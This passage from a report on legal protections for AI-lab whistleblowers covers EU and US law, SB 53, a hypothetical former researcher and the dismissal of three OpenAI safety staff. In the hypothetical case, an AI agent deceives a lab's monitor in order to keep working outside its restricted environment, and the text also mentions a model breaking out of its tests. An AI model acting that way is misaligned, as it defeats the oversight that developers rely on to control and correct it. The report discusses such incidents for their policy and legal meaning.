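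European law gives former staff the broadest protection. The EU's whistleblower directive covers people whose job has ended, and LawAI notes that it can also protect their family members. Since August 2026 it has applied to breaches of the AI Act. A whistleblower may go to the press if the authorities fail to act in time, or if the breach could be an imminent danger to the public. Staff cannot sign these rights away in a contract. But the directive operates through national laws in Europe, so it may be of little help to an American who has worked only in California.

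The Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), a bill from three Republicans and three Democrats, would fill the largest gap in U.S. protection for AI whistleblowers. It counts a failure to deal with a substantial and specific danger as an "AI violation", even if the company has broken no law. It would cover former employees and contractors. A whistleblower who wins their case could get their job back with double the lost pay, and no contract could waive these rights.

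In June 2026 two of the bill's sponsors, Chuck Grassley and Chris Coons, proposed nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress has to pass. Sayidali and colleagues called this the proposal's best chance of a vote. They have an interest in the subject, since one of them, Koch, helps AI whistleblowers, but their main complaint about current law is hard to dispute. If an employee noticed, before an accident like the one at Hugging Face, that a model could break out of its tests, it is unclear whether they could safely warn the government.

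The bill's remedies mostly concern jobs, so it would help former employees less than it seems to. It forbids companies to blacklist or harass them, but does not specify whether suing them under an NDA would count as retaliation. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a support group, wants Congress to add a ban on using confidentiality and nondisparagement agreements this way, modelled on the SEC's rule. It also wants protection for people who go public after reporting has failed or when the danger is imminent.

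### A former researcher and an unreported incident

Suppose a safety researcher left a California lab three months ago. She signed an NDA but no nondisparagement agreement, and still owns shares. Shortly before leaving, she saw an AI agent deceive the lab's monitoring software so that it could keep working outside its restricted environment. She has good reason to think the lab never reported this to the state.

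Her legal position depends first on whether the event was a "critical safety incident" under SB 53. Most of the categories require death, injury or other harm. The one that fits covers a model that uses deception to subvert its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Lawyers could argue at length over that last condition. If the event qualifies, the lab had 15 days to report it and broke the law by staying silent. She would then be reporting a suspected violation as well as a safety concern, and the older laws protect reports of suspected violations.

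A former employee cannot easily check whether the lab reported an incident, because *SB 53* exempts incident reports from California's public records law, according to the bill's digest. LawAI notes that an employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that the company made no report. Labs therefore have a reason to tell staff when they report an incident.

Former employees are safest reporting to a regulator. California's Office of Emergency Services must accept incident reports from any member of the public, so they don't have to prove that they still count as employees. If they report in confidence, federal law protects them from a trade secret claim. The lab could still sue them under an NDA. They would probably win, because courts are generally reluctant to enforce contracts that stop people reporting lawbreaking to the authorities, but they would have to pay a lawyer. Their case would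 be weaker if they had copied documents before leaving.

**Congress.** She can probably tell a member of Congress or committee staff about the suspected violation in confidence, because the immunity covers disclosures to government officials. A televised hearing is not confidential, so she would do better to ask the committee to subpoena her, which would put her in a position similar to Wigand's in Mississippi. If the incident broke no law, no federal statute clearly protects her, though the proposed Act would.

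The former employee may tell a journalist anything already public, explain how monitoring works in general, and say that she thinks the lab is careless, but she may not describe the incident. None of the American protections in the table covers disclosures to the press. The journalist could usually publish what she said without much legal risk, but the lab could sue the former employee, and it might be able to identify her if few people knew enough to be the source.

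A former employee who tells colleagues at her own nonprofit a lab's secret is legally in much the same position as if she had told any other outsider, however good the group's purpose. If the group published the details, the lab might sue it as well. She can use her general skill and tell colleagues which kinds of failure to look for in the lab's public reports. But an oddly precise question to the lab could reveal the secret, which is why METR forbids its staff even to confirm what METR cannot see.

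The nonprofit could still usefully pay for her lawyer and argue for stricter reporting rules. But it would have to make its public case with evidence an outsider could also have found. Its readers would not know whether a warning came from general knowledge or from something its founder had seen.

A report to the authorities may also achieve little. LawAI says the Office of Emergency Services has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour, and the attorney general has no clear mandate to act when nobody has broken the law. The state can fine a company at most $10,000 per violation for retaliating against a whistleblower, which is trivial for a company with over $500 million in annual revenue. A successful lawsuit by the whistleblower would cost the company more.

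### Three dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI fired three safety employees around the start of October 2026, and the dispute shows how little protection staff have for talking to outside evaluators. Tomek Korbak had been METR's technical contact during its investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Mikita Balesni, a founding member of Apollo Research, had also worked on that investigation. Jasmine Wang, a manager, had coined the term "pacing" for a deliberate slowdown of AI development.

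On 1 October, nearly three weeks after Altman had promised evaluators "employee-like access", The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed Korbak, Wang and Balesni. OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information. On 8 October they published a letter to the committees that oversee safety at the company, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They denied leaking to the press and said they had never dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required.

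Each also gave a separate account:

- Korbak said that OpenAI had told him, only verbally, that it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR. He wrote that "talking to METR was my job", according to Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*.
- Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning readable to humans. He said he had removed sensitive details before sharing material and had kept his managers informed. In his exit call, OpenAI told him he was talking too much to outside safety groups.
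- Wang said that OpenAI's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She had been given access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes.

OpenAI replied that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). It told NPR that all three had broken its policies more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). CBS News quotes the company as saying that it acted after "a thorough investigation" (*OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026).

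Both accounts are hard to test. OpenAI has not described any violation, though employers often keep quiet about dismissals for legal reasons or to protect privacy. The three gave specific explanations, but they had an obvious interest in looking blameless, and Wang confirms that she opened the email. Korbak's and Balesni's claims about what they were told are consistent with each other, but OpenAI has not publicly connected the firings to METR. Unlike outsiders, the Safety and Security Committee, which received the letter, could ask for the investigation file.

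Sayidali and colleagues describe an earlier case with the same problem. In January, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said her objections were unrelated and gave another reason, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues argue that it is almost impossible to prove such a dismissal was retaliation.

SB 53 may not help the three even if they are right. All three worked on safety, so they were probably covered employees. But the law protects reports to the attorney general, federal authorities and responsible people inside the company, and METR is none of these. LawAI adds that SB 53 doesn't protect evaluators from retaliation, so a lab could stop working with one that spoke to the state.

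The three feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to stop working with METR or to give evaluators much less access. OpenAI did not stop working with METR, which was part of its November agreements with evaluators. Whether the dismissals led to much less access is harder to judge, because OpenAI might have limited Apollo's assessors to approved employees even without the dispute. In their letter, the three had asked for clear rules on how staff may work with outside safety groups, and the approved list is clear but much stricter than they wanted.

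They also claim that former colleagues are now afraid to speak. This is plausible because a careful employee who saw METR's main contact lose his job would get written permission before sending an evaluator anything. But the evidence so far comes from the people who were fired and their supporters. In an internal memo that OpenAI gave to NPR, a research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns", and added that the company strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations.

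### Groups that advise AI whistleblowers

Several nonprofits now help people at AI labs decide whether and how to speak. According to Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*, staff can get free legal and technical advice through the AI Whistleblower Initiative. The technical advice is useful because an employee may not know whether a worrying result is dangerous or routine, and cannot ask most outside experts without breaking an NDA. The initiative also lets insiders ask experts questions without revealing confidential details.

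Psst, another nonprofit, runs an encrypted store where people can leave information before deciding what to do with it. If several people at a company deposit similar concerns, Psst's lawyers can bring them together. This addresses a problem Wigand had, since a person who speaks up alone is easy to identify and sue. Whistleblower Aid, which helped Haugen, and the Signals Network advise people from many industries.

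Someone who contacts one of these groups should ask for a lawyer first, because federal trade secret immunity covers a confidential disclosure to "an attorney" about a suspected violation of law, but not one to a campaigner or engineer at the same nonprofit. A lawyer can also report to the authorities without naming the client.

Some of the groups' leaders campaign as well as advise. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, which Koch (2026) wrote with Alex Turner and Psst's co-founder Amber Scorah, used the October firings to argue against the voluntary accord that the labs had signed with President Trump. It complained that OpenAI had promised to share information with evaluators and then reportedly fired people for doing so. The argument is strong if the three researchers' account is right, but Koch, Turner and Scorah had little more information than anyone else. Publicity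 about whistleblowers also helps the groups raise money, while a particular client may be better off with a report that gets no publicity.

That makes the groups' effect hard to measure. Successful cases may never become public, and a lab that fixes a problem after a private warning has no reason to say who prompted it. Some figures should come from California, where the attorney general must begin publishing annual summaries of whistleblower reports by 1 January 2027, according to Fisher Phillips' *California lawmakers pass landmark AI transparency law for frontier models*.
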